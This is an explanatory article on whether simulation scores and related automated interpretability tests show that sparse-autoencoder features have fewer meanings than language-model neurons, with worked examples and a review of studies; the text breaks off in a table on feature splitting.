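# Simulation scores as evidence about polysemanticity in neurons and sparse-autoencoder features

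## What is compared and how the score is computed

A simulation score measures how well a language model can predict when a component of another language model is active, given a short written explanation of that component. A team at OpenAI introduced the measure in 2023 for interpreting neural networks too large to inspect by hand. Other researchers soon applied it to sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's internal activity in terms of learned "features". These features usually scored higher than the model's own neurons.

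The common interpretation of that gap is that a feature has one meaning while a neuron has several. The same scores could also arise because features are just easier to describe in one sentence, or because the method puts neurons at a disadvantage by allowing each only one explanation. How to interpret the gap depends largely on how researchers compute the score and which text they use.

### Neurons, features and superposition

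A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. A *neuron* is one coordinate of a hidden layer after the layer has applied its nonlinearity (a simple function, such as one that sets negative values to zero). Its value on a given token is its activation. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model on which this work began, has 307,200 neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

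A neuron is *monosemantic* if it is active for a single meaning and *polysemantic* if it is active for several unrelated ones. Many neurons are polysemantic, which makes them harder to interpret. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

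One proposed cause of polysemanticity is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, suppose two neurons have to represent three topics. Chess activates only the first neuron, baking activates only the second, and tax law activates both equally. Each neuron is polysemantic because it is active for two topics, but the pair still identifies the topic. This fails only when chess and baking occur on the same token, because that combination looks like tax law. Superposition therefore depends on features being rarely active.

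If the hypothesis is right, the meanings are still there, lying along directions that cut across several neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It rebuilds a layer's activations from a few active entries of a larger learned dictionary. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues give in *SAEBench* (2025), with $x$ for the layer's activations on one token:

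$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E) \qquad \text{(encoder)}$$
$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D \qquad \text{(decoder)}$$
$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 \qquad \text{(loss)}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises the total size of the entries of $h$, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of $h$ is one *SAE feature* (some papers say "latent"), with its own activation on every token.

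Suppose the miniature's encoder has one unit-length row per topic and a bias of −0.75. On a chess token, the chess entry is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The tax-law entry, which overlaps with chess, is 0.71 − 0.75 = −0.04, so ReLU sets it to zero. Each entry is now active for only one topic. But the bias also cuts the correct entry to a quarter of its size, which makes the reconstruction too weak, so training has to balance this error against unwanted activations from overlap.

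Dictionaries for real networks are large. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic researchers Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted more than 4,000 features from a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) examined by hand a feature that is active mostly on apostrophes and more weakly on other punctuation. When they removed it from the model's computation, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", the usual next token in "let's" and in possessives. The feature misses some apostrophes, such as those in "we'll" and "don't", which other features in the same dictionary handle.

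Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Its coordinates are not neurons in the sense used here, because no nonlinearity acts on them individually and there is little reason to expect meanings to line up with them. They are therefore an easier baseline for SAE features to beat than neurons are. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons separately. In statements that apply to both neurons and SAE features, *unit* means either one.

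### The protocol, step by step

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, which uses models in three roles. The *subject* is the model under study. The *explainer* writes an explanation of one unit, and the *simulator* predicts the unit's activations from that explanation alone. In the original work, GPT-2 XL was the subject, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

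The first step is to run the subject model over a large body of text and record every neuron's activation on every token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report 50,000 excerpts in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, and add that the team kept the 20 on which a neuron was most active.

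Raw activations have no natural scale, so the next step converts them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. The explainer then receives five of the top excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its number, and writes a short phrase. A typical phrase, for one of the SAE features of Cunningham and colleagues, is "Legal terms and court case references".

The simulator receives the phrase and some fresh text without any activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The prediction is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the simulator assigns to each. For example, if the simulator puts 60% on 0, 30% on 5 and 10% on 10, the prediction is 2.5. This method requires the model's internal probabilities, which OpenAI's public interface did not provide for GPT-4, so Cunningham and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both used versions of GPT-3.5 as the simulator instead.

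The last step compares predictions with reality. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and put a bar over each for its mean. The *simulation score* is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, with 1 for perfect agreement up to scale and 0 for no linear relation.

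In this example with ten tokens and invented activations, the unit responds to "stop" when a negation comes before it, and a little to the negation itself. The proposed explanation is "the word 'stop'".

| Token | The | bus | stop | is | closed | , | so | don't | stop | there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

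The means are 1.2 and 1.6. The numerator is 60.8, and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 89.6 and 102.4, so the score is 60.8 / √(89.6 × 102.4), or about 0.63. With the explanation changed to "the word 'stop' after a negation", the simulator no longer predicts 8 on "bus stop", and the score rises to 0.98.

Multiplying all the simulated values by the same positive number doesn't change the score, so a simulator that gets the pattern right at half the true strength loses no points. Missing a strong activation lowers the score far more than missing a weak one, because deviations enter the formula as products and squares. The mismatch of 2 on "don't" therefore hardly affects the score. An explanation's *score ceiling* is the highest score it could reach with perfect simulation. A simulator given only "the word 'stop'" has to treat both occurrences alike, which puts the ceiling on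 this text at 0.63. The actual score can fall below the ceiling when the simulator misapplies a good explanation.

Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues preferred an interventional standard, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running and measures how much its output changes. Because this was expensive, they used correlation, which proved a reasonable proxy. Bills and colleagues also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores, in case GPT-4 was writing explanations in phrases that it could use for simulation but that meant nothing to a human reader.

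### Which text gets scored

These scores depend on the text used to compute the correlation. *Random-only scoring* uses randomly chosen fragments. *Top-and-random scoring* also includes fragments that strongly activate the unit. Random-only scoring seems fairer, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that it would be with a large enough sample.

Their samples were small because simulation is costly. For each unit, they took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a web-text corpus and selected the 20 on which the unit was most active. GPT-4 used 5 of these to write the explanation. The simulator then predicted the unit's activations on another 5 strongly activating fragments and 5 random ones, 640 tokens in all.

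A sample of 640 random tokens may include few or no activations from a unit with low *density*, the fraction of tokens on which it is active. If a unit is active on one token in a thousand, and its activations fall independently, a plain random draw of 640 tokens misses them all about 53% of the time. The correlation is then undefined because every recorded activation is zero. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by requiring the random fragments to show some variation in activation. Because this still left few of the strong activations that dominate the correlation, they expected random-only scores to understate the true correlation, and made top-and-random their default.

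The protocol also gives no score to a unit if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments (0.04%). Published averages therefore cover only the units that are active often enough to measure.

Atkinson and Feucht mention another motive for top-and-random scoring. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know whether their method would work if someone solved that problem. Scoring on top-activating text was a way to test this. A neuron's strongest activations may well come from just one of its meanings, so an explanation of that meaning alone can score well. Bills and colleagues thus adopted this form of the score partly to set polysemanticity aside, but researchers have used it as evidence about polysemanticity. A high top-and-random score is therefore only weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning.

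Low scores are ambiguous too, as OpenAI recognised from the start. The vast majority of the GPT-4 explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI described as accounting for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior". In its summary of the work, OpenAI noted that a short explanation might fail because the neuron is highly polysemantic, or because it represents a single concept that people do not understand or have no words for. In the second case the neuron is monosemantic but still scores badly. OpenAI also noted that the method treats a neuron purely as a response to input text. A neuron active on full stops might be used to prepare a capital letter or to count sentences, and the explanation would be the same either way.

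A weak explainer can also produce a low score. Lee and colleagues showed this by changing only the layout of the explainer's prompt. The original layout interleaved every token with its activation, while theirs showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the new layout raised the mean score of randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, or about 30%. With GPT-4 as explainer, the difference almost disappeared. The neurons were the same throughout, so an average simulation score depends on the explainer and simulator as well as the unit.

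### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation scoring has become less common as dictionaries have grown to millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating one feature over 100 short passages takes about 105,000 input tokens, even with the more efficient variant. The paper's two main replacement methods take under 20,000 each.

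In *detection*, a judge model reads the explanation and a passage, then decides whether the passage activates the unit anywhere. In *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to pick out the passages that are marked correctly. EleutherAI, the research group that developed both methods, described how it built the tests in a July 2024 post. For detection, it drew five activating passages from each tenth of the unit's activation range, plus twenty passages that did not activate the unit. For fuzzing, it drew seven activating passages from each tenth and marked the wrong tokens in two of the seven.

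Both rest on a different idea of what an explanation is for. Paulo and colleagues treat it as a classifier that should separate text that activates a unit from text that does not. They argue that this loses little, since an SAE feature is almost always zero and most of its variance comes from whether it is active at all. This argument is good for sparse features but weaker for a dense unit, active on a large fraction of tokens, where the differences between weak and strong activity carry more of the information.

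SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations for sparse autoencoders, uses a variant of detection. The judge, GPT-4o mini, sees 14 passages in shuffled order: 10 random, 2 from the unit's strongest activations and 2 sampled in proportion to activation strength. The score is the share of passages the judge classifies correctly. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), each passage is a window of 21 tokens and counts as active if the unit's activation exceeds 1% of its maximum anywhere in the window.

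These numbers are on a different scale from correlations. If a rare feature is silent on all 10 random windows, a judge that ignored the explanation and always answered "inactive" would be right on 10 of 14 windows, for a score of 0.71. Correlation is undefined for the same constant prediction, so it would not earn a simulation score of 0.71.

The measures partly agree. EleutherAI averaged detection and fuzzing accuracy for each explanation and found a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, which leaves more than 60% of the variance unshared. Paulo and colleagues found that simulation scores correlate more closely with fuzzing than with detection, since simulation and fuzzing both depend mostly on knowing which tokens are active, whereas an explanation can still score well on detection if it identifies the right kind of passage but the wrong word within it.

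The explanation "the word 'stop'" can score well even if the unit is silent on some uses of the word, such as "bus stop". In fuzzing, the wrong marks fall on arbitrary tokens such as "closed", so the broad explanation is enough to spot them. In detection, a passage about a bus stop would expose the error, but twenty passages drawn at random are unlikely to include one. EleutherAI concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, and makes the same criticism of simulation, where marking every "stop" can still earn a high correlation. The protocol of Cunningham and colleagues is a weaker test still, because every scored fragment contains some activity, so the simulator never has to recognise a passage on which the unit stays silent throughout.

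Fuzzing and detection scores agree with human ratings about as well as simulation scores do, so the ratings give no reason to treat simulation as the true measure and the newer methods as approximations. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the passages they were meant to describe, using 700 passages in total. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Lower detection or fuzzing scores for neurons than for SAE features are separate evidence from a gap in simulation scores, because detection and fuzzing use a wider range of activations and penalize errors differently.

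## The view that higher scores show features with fewer meanings

Proponents of this view start from superposition and use the scores to test it. Anthropic's public summary of its work on Claude says that many neurons together represent each concept, and each neuron helps to represent many concepts. A short phrase about one neuron will therefore miss much of what activates it. If a dictionary recovers the separate features, phrases written for its entries should predict activations better than phrases written for neurons, and they generally do.

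The example with chess, baking and tax law shows the size of the effect in a simple case. The first neuron has an activation of 1 on chess tokens and 0.71 on tax-law tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens with ten of each, a simulator given the explanation "chess" correctly predicts the activation on every chess token but misses the activation on every tax-law token, so the neuron scores about 0.81. The dictionary's chess entry is active only on chess tokens, so it scores 1 with the same explanation.

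The prediction carries some evidential weight because an SAE's training doesn't directly reward entries that are easy to describe. Neither term of the loss refers to what the text means. If the entries still follow topics, scripts and word types that people recognise, a natural explanation is that the network's activations already had that structure. Anthropic chose a tool as simple as an SAE because it worried that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot access, whereas an SAE computes its entries in much the same way as the network's own layers do.

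Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Anthropic trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text contains four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to split its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

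An SAE instead minimises squared error, which need not favour such mixtures, so each of its features can still have fewer meanings than a neuron does. But the gap in scores would look the same whether superposition or this second mechanism had mixed the neurons' meanings. The gap is therefore at best evidence about how many meanings a unit has, and much weaker evidence about why it has that many.

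### Residual-stream features in Pythia-70M

Cunningham and colleagues ran their main comparison on Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. Their dictionary had twice as many entries as the stream has coordinates. They scored 150 features from each layer against 150 directions from each of four alternatives:

- the default basis, meaning the coordinates of the residual stream themselves;
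- random directions;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most;
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions whose activations are statistically independent and far from a bell curve.

For the default basis and the random directions they replaced negative activations with zero, because SAE features are never negative either.

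The SAE features led by a wide margin on top-and-random score in the early layers, but their lead shrank with depth. ICA had roughly caught up by layer 4, and the SAE offered minimal improvement in layer 5, the last layer.

The absolute scores were modest even where the lead over the baselines was large. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of the layer 1 dictionary, in arbitrary order, and their scores average 0.31. The explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no information. Features can therefore beat the baselines on average even if nobody has yet explained many of them well.

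Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the decline in scores in later layers may come as much from the explanations as from the features. Later features build on earlier ones and may be more complex. The best description of a late feature is also often its effect on the output, which the explainer was not given. For example, one feature in the last layer is active on tokens inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all variants of the closing parenthesis. Its purpose is obvious from those output tokens but hard to see from the text it is active on, which is a mix of dates, acronyms and phrases.

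This defence is reasonable, but ICA's near-parity with the SAE in layer 4 still counts somewhat against the superposition explanation. Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as there are coordinates, so it can't separate a set of features that outnumbers them. If it still nearly matches the SAE, much of the gain in that layer must come from choosing better directions rather than having more of them. Consistent with this, Cunningham and colleagues found equally high scores in dictionaries with fewer entries than the residual stream has dimensions. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so the extra features captured something, but the score is an average over entries and doesn't measure how many features the network has.

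One smaller result supports superposition. When many features overlap along an arbitrary direction, their combined interference should roughly follow a bell curve, so a direction that matches a single real feature should stand out by its rare, large activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that features with more positively skewed activations tended to score higher. The correlation was about 0.2, which has the predicted sign but accounts for only about 4% of the variance in scores.

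The bigger difficulty is that the baseline is the residual stream's coordinates, which aren't neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found these coordinates no more interpretable than random directions, so scoring higher than the coordinates doesn't show that SAE features have fewer meanings than neurons do.

A language model's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayers, so those are the relevant place for that comparison. Cunningham and colleagues report mixed success there. They found many features more interpretable than the neurons, but also many *dead* features, which are never active on any text in the corpus. Outside the early layers, fewer than half the features in a dictionary with twice as many entries as neurons might be active enough to score. Their published MLP comparison used a dictionary with only as many entries as the layer had neurons.

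Dead features don't obviously bias the comparison, since a feature that never activates has no meanings to count. But they limit what the comparison can show. If there are fewer live features than neurons, the live features can't be the larger set that superposition predicts, however clear each one is.

### Neurons against features in a one-layer model

*Towards Monosemanticity* avoids most of these problems. Anthropic fitted the SAE directly to the activations of the 512 neurons in its one-layer model, using 8 billion samples, so the neurons and features being compared come from the same layer. The dictionary the team studied most closely has 4,096 features. Setting aside 168 that were dead and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million leaves 3,636, or about seven per neuron.

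One of these features is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No neuron matches this feature. The neuron whose activations correlate best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Superposition would predict this mixture, since two languages rarely occur on the same token. In the feature's dictionary vector, 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1. The team also found a matching feature in a second model trained from a different random starting point. The two features have a correlation of 0.91.

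The Arabic example is strong evidence of its kind because a computer can check whether a character is Arabic, so the test needs no written explanation or simulator. But Anthropic picked the example for that reason, and says so. Another of its examples, a feature for fantasy games, has no such simple test. To learn about typical features, the team used three tests on features and neurons it had not picked by hand.

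In the first, a human annotator rated the units without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them, so that a neuron would not seem monosemantic because of its strongest activations alone. The annotator formed one interpretation of each unit and scored it out of 14, with up to 3 points for confidence, 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted, 3 for how well the output tokens fitted, and 3 for how specific the interpretation was.

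The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could not form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but called that threshold very subjective.

These numbers are so different that it would take a large bias to produce them from equally clear units. However, the sample is small, with 412 intervals from 162 units, or two to three per unit. The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was also a co-author on the paper. Even with the labels hidden, someone who has looked at many SAE features may recognise one from its pattern of activity. A replication with outside annotators would be more convincing than a larger sample from the same person.

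The simulation test also covered the whole activation range. Claude 2 wrote an explanation from 49 short examples. In a fresh session, it used only that explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each, for a total of 540 predictions per unit. Thirty of these examples came from across the unit's activation range, and ten were random. The other twenty contained the tokens that activate the unit most, but in different contexts.

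Those twenty make this a harder test than the top-and-random protocol. In the earlier example, they would include "bus stop", which counts against the broad explanation "the word 'stop'". The team also used Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of predicted and true activations. This gives weak activations more influence than Pearson correlation does. A unit scored zero if Claude predicted the same value everywhere.

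Features again scored significantly higher than neurons, and Pearson correlation gave almost the same result. Claude sometimes failed to mark off its final explanation, so the predictor received its full reasoning, which contained more specific words. This happened for 19% of neurons and 13% of features, so it could only have helped the neurons by comparison. The team found no significant effect on the scores.

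The last test measured how well the explanations predicted each unit's effect on the model's output. This effect is easy to calculate in a one-layer model, because each unit has a nearly linear effect on the *logits*, the numbers that determine how probable each possible next token is. For each unit, the team took 50 tokens that it promotes strongly and 50 random ones. Claude then judged, from the explanation it had already written, whether each token would plausibly come next when the unit was active. Guessing gives 50%. Claude averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons. The medians were 74% and 53%, which suggests that the typical neuron was barely above chance and that a minority with coherent outputs raised the neuron average.

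Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments Anthropic published alongside the paper, repeated the basic experiment on another one-layer model and found that a significant fraction of the features were interpretable. He also measured how many neurons each feature's dictionary vector draws on. A single neuron explained about 4% of features well, and between two and ten neurons explained another 4%. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons. These figures don't measure how many meanings a feature has, but they show that the SAE's features weren't just the clearest neurons relabelled.

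### The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is a favourable case because it probably has fewer features to find than a large model. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the comparison to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Their work first appeared in 2024 and again as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026). They trained three SAEs, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle of the model, and compared features from the smallest with neurons.

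They first checked whether the SAE had just rediscovered individual neurons from earlier MLP layers, which is possible in principle because the residual stream collects those layers' outputs. They calculated the correlation between each feature in a random subset and every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. In a random sample of the best matches, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning between the feature and the neuron.

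They then read through 50 random neurons and 50 random features and found that the neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically active in several unrelated contexts. They also scored 100 of each with the simulation method from *Towards Monosemanticity*, this time with Claude 3 Opus as both explainer and simulator. The features scored significantly higher on average.

A further test measured *specificity*, which relates more directly to how many meanings a unit has. Claude 3 Opus rated how well each passage that activates a unit matched the unit's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the activating text). A polysemantic unit should score low, because many of its activating passages will be about something else. Features were significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

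Simulation scores are correlations, so they also fall when the simulator predicts activity where there is none or gets the strengths wrong, and neither mistake shows that a unit has a second meaning. But the specificity test is limited too. It uses only text on which the unit is active, so it can't detect a feature that is inactive on half the passages its description covers. *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges this and offers only a basic check, in which the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

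The names of features can also make them sound more specific than they are. According to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, researchers name features after their strongest examples, but most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Anthropic also found in both studies that features become less specific as their activations weaken.

The comparison in Sonnet is less direct than the one in the one-layer model, because the features come from the residual stream and the neurons from MLP layers. This difference in location could explain some of the gap in scores. A residual-stream feature can depend on everything the model has computed up to that point, while a neuron contributes one step of the computation. A step may be harder to describe than a result, even if the step has a single purpose. An SAE trained on one of Sonnet's MLP layers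 would have given a cleaner test.

### Why agreement between tests counts for more than the score

In its account of the one-layer results, Anthropic puts the blinded human rating first and presents the automated scores as additional evidence. That order is right because a simulation score can be high for reasons that have little to do with the network. Features from a model with shuffled weights had a higher median score than features from the real model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values do nearly as well on automated interpretability as fully trained ones.

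The output-token test is especially useful against this doubt. An SAE trains only on activations, without information about which tokens they promote. If an explanation of one of its features also picks out the right output tokens, the feature probably corresponds to something the rest of the network uses. The shuffled model supports this, since its features stayed at 50% on the output-token test despite their high simulation scores. The human rating helps with a different worry, that features might merely suit the habits of a language model that both writes and applies the explanations.

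Agreement between the tests is stronger evidence if the tests are independent. If each of the three tests had a one-in-three chance of favouring features for some reason unrelated to meaning, and those reasons were independent, all three would mislead together only one time in 27. With a single flaw behind all three, they would do so one time in three.

The tests in *Towards Monosemanticity* fall between these extremes. They all use the same small model and the same dictionary. The human rubric gave points for sensible output tokens, so it overlaps with the output-token test. The output-token test reused the explanations from the simulation test, which Claude wrote after seeing each unit's top output tokens. The team held those tokens out of the scoring, but they still help predict the others. If a unit's ten most promoted tokens are all Arabic characters, many of the next fifty probably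 are too.

These tests also share a limitation that careful sampling cannot remove. The annotator had to settle on one interpretation of each unit, Claude wrote one explanation, and the output-token test reused that explanation. A neuron with three clear meanings would do badly on all of these tests, and so would a neuron with a single meaning that takes a paragraph to describe.

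## The view that features are only easier to describe in one sentence

A more sceptical interpretation of the gap starts from the rule that each unit gets a single short description. The argument has five steps:

1. A simulation score belongs to a unit, an explanation format, an explainer and a simulator together. It isn't a property of the unit alone.
2. The usual format is one short sentence.
3. With the explainer and simulator fixed, the score therefore ranks units by how well one short sentence fits them.
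4. Understanding a layer is a different quantity, which depends on all the layer's units at once.
5. A higher average score for features therefore doesn't show that anyone understands the layer better.

The first step has good support. OpenAI raised the scores of the same neurons by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its explanations in light of the neurons' activations on them. The explanation of a given unit also depends on which examples the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer given only the strongest activations often writes a concise, specific phrase that misses the rest of the unit's range. An explainer given examples from the whole range can write something too broad to be useful.

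Some researchers doubt that a short English description is the right format for an explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats an explanation as a claim that a neuron is active on all and only the text that refers to some concept. By that standard, even GPT-4's most confident explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had high error rates. Atkinson and Feucht quote the paper's suggestion that a programming language might be a better medium than English. In vision research, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) offers a milder alternative, in which an explanation can combine several text labels and a single label is an explanation of length 1. According to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), most tools for reading the residual stream still return a label, a token or a sentence, and researchers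 dispute whether these reflect the model under study or the describer's own knowledge.

The format can also put features at a disadvantage. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. One phrase can describe its effect, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. The score is low because the format describes a feature's inputs rather than its effects, so it isn't evidence that the feature has several meanings.

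### Counting sentences for a whole layer

Suppose that each of the 512 neurons in Anthropic's one-layer model has eight meanings, each of the 4,096 features has one, and every meaning takes one sentence to describe. A full description then takes 4,096 sentences whether it covers the neurons or the features. But if a neuron's eight meanings are rare, equally strong and non-overlapping, a one-sentence explanation of it can score at most about 0.35, while one for a feature can reach 1. Switching from neurons to features could therefore almost triple the average score without shortening the full description.

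This example assumes that each meaning belongs to only one neuron. Under superposition, many neurons share each meaning, so describing the neurons one by one means repeating it. The Arabic feature, for instance, has sizeable weights on 27 neurons. If all 3,636 usable features were spread that widely, describing the neurons separately would take about 98,000 sentences, or roughly 190 per neuron. This estimate is probably too high, because the Arabic feature may not be typical and its three largest weights are negative, so it lowers those neurons' activations. Still, Neel Nanda's finding that most features draw on many neurons suggests the repetition is real.

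Writing down each meaning once and listing the neurons that share it would avoid the repetition, but that list would be a dictionary of features. The equal sentence count is therefore a good reason not to rely on average scores, but it does little to show that neurons and features describe a layer equally well.

### What a sentence count leaves out

A count of sentences ignores how many units are active on a given input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, measure this by treating an SAE as a code for sending a layer's activations to someone else. Among SAEs that reconstruct the activations to a given accuracy, they prefer the one with the shortest message, which they call the minimal description length. The sender transmits the decoder once and the active features for every token, so the second part dominates on a large dataset. Its length in bits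 per token is at most about

$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

where $L_0$ is the number of active features, $B$ is the number of bits for each activation value, and $D$ is the size of the dictionary. The term $\log_2 D$ is the cost of specifying which feature is active.

For an SAE on GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 raw values at the same precision takes 5,376. A dictionary could instead have one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, with only one entry active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues put this at 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006 (7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257, where 50,257 is the size of GPT-2's vocabulary). The larger figure comes from multiplying the two terms instead of adding them. The SAE's message is still the shortest, but by a smaller margin, and it loses 7%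 of the variance while the other two schemes lose none.

The 768 raw values are also residual-stream coordinates, not neurons. Neurons are a stronger baseline because many may be inactive on any given token, and a sender can skip the inactive ones. In the one-layer model, specifying one of 512 neurons takes 9 bits and specifying one of 4,096 features takes 12. With 7 more bits for the value, each active neuron takes 16 bits and each active feature takes 19. Features therefore give a shorter message only if the number of active features is less than about 84% of the number of active neurons.

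Recent work makes this condition look less certain. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. The paper studies circuits, the groups of units that together produce a particular behaviour, so its result is more about how many units a researcher has to follow than how many are active on each token. But if a researcher has to follow about as many features as neurons, features lose one of their main advantages, even if each feature is easier to name.

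Counting sentences also doesn't measure how much of the layer the units reconstruct. Neurons reconstruct it perfectly, since they are the layer. Anthropic found that its 4,096 features recovered 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides. A dictionary of 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, but describing each feature in one sentence would take 256 sentences for every neuron in the layer. Anthropic expects each further gain to require more and more features.

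*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) argues that exact reconstruction is less useful if nobody can explain most of the neurons. It treats completeness as a separate goal from the interpretability of individual units. Methods that explain neurons one at a time typically work only for neurons that are highly selective for some concept, and studying every neuron in a layer takes an impractical amount of human attention.

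Finally, a sentence count doesn't measure whether people can understand the units separately. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this *independent additivity*, meaning that the explanation of several active units together is roughly the sum of their individual explanations. In the earlier example with chess, baking and tax law, a reader has to compare the two neurons to identify tax law, but can identify it from the dictionary's tax-law entry alone. With 512 neurons there are 130,816 pairs to compare, before considering larger groups. Being able to understand the units separately is the best reason to think that features make a layer easier to understand.

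A short description length doesn't guarantee interpretable features, however. Anthropic had earlier looked for the dictionary that minimised the total information in the SAE and the data, but found that this measure didn't generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token could score better than sparser ones because they reconstructed the activations more accurately. Description length can help check what an average score leaves out, but it can't replace a test of whether people understand the features.

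### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary trained on the same layer often has several narrow features where a smaller dictionary had one broader feature. Anthropic calls this *feature splitting*. Its 512-entry dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three, and the 16,384-entry dictionary had many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

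Splitting features can raise scores because a short phrase covers more of what activates a narrow unit. The average score can therefore rise as the dictionary grows, even though the layer hasn't changed. But narrower features aren't always easier to name. Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters and another to digits, while the third followed no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found they contained ordinary text.

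An explainer that missed this might label all three features "base64 text", and that label could still get a high detection score for each, because randomly chosen passages almost never contain base64. EleutherAI noted that this weakness worsens as features become sparser and more specific. Its harder test checks whether an explanation can distinguish a feature's contexts from those of features with similar decoder directions.

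Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show when splitting shortens a description. Suppose two on-off features, A and B, are each present on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can represent them separately, or it can split them into three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always reduces the average number of active features, so a preference for sparsity always favours it. Description length favours it only if A and B occur together often enough:

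| Tokens with both A and B | Active features per token, unsplit | Active features per token, split | Bits per token, unsplit | Bits per token, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
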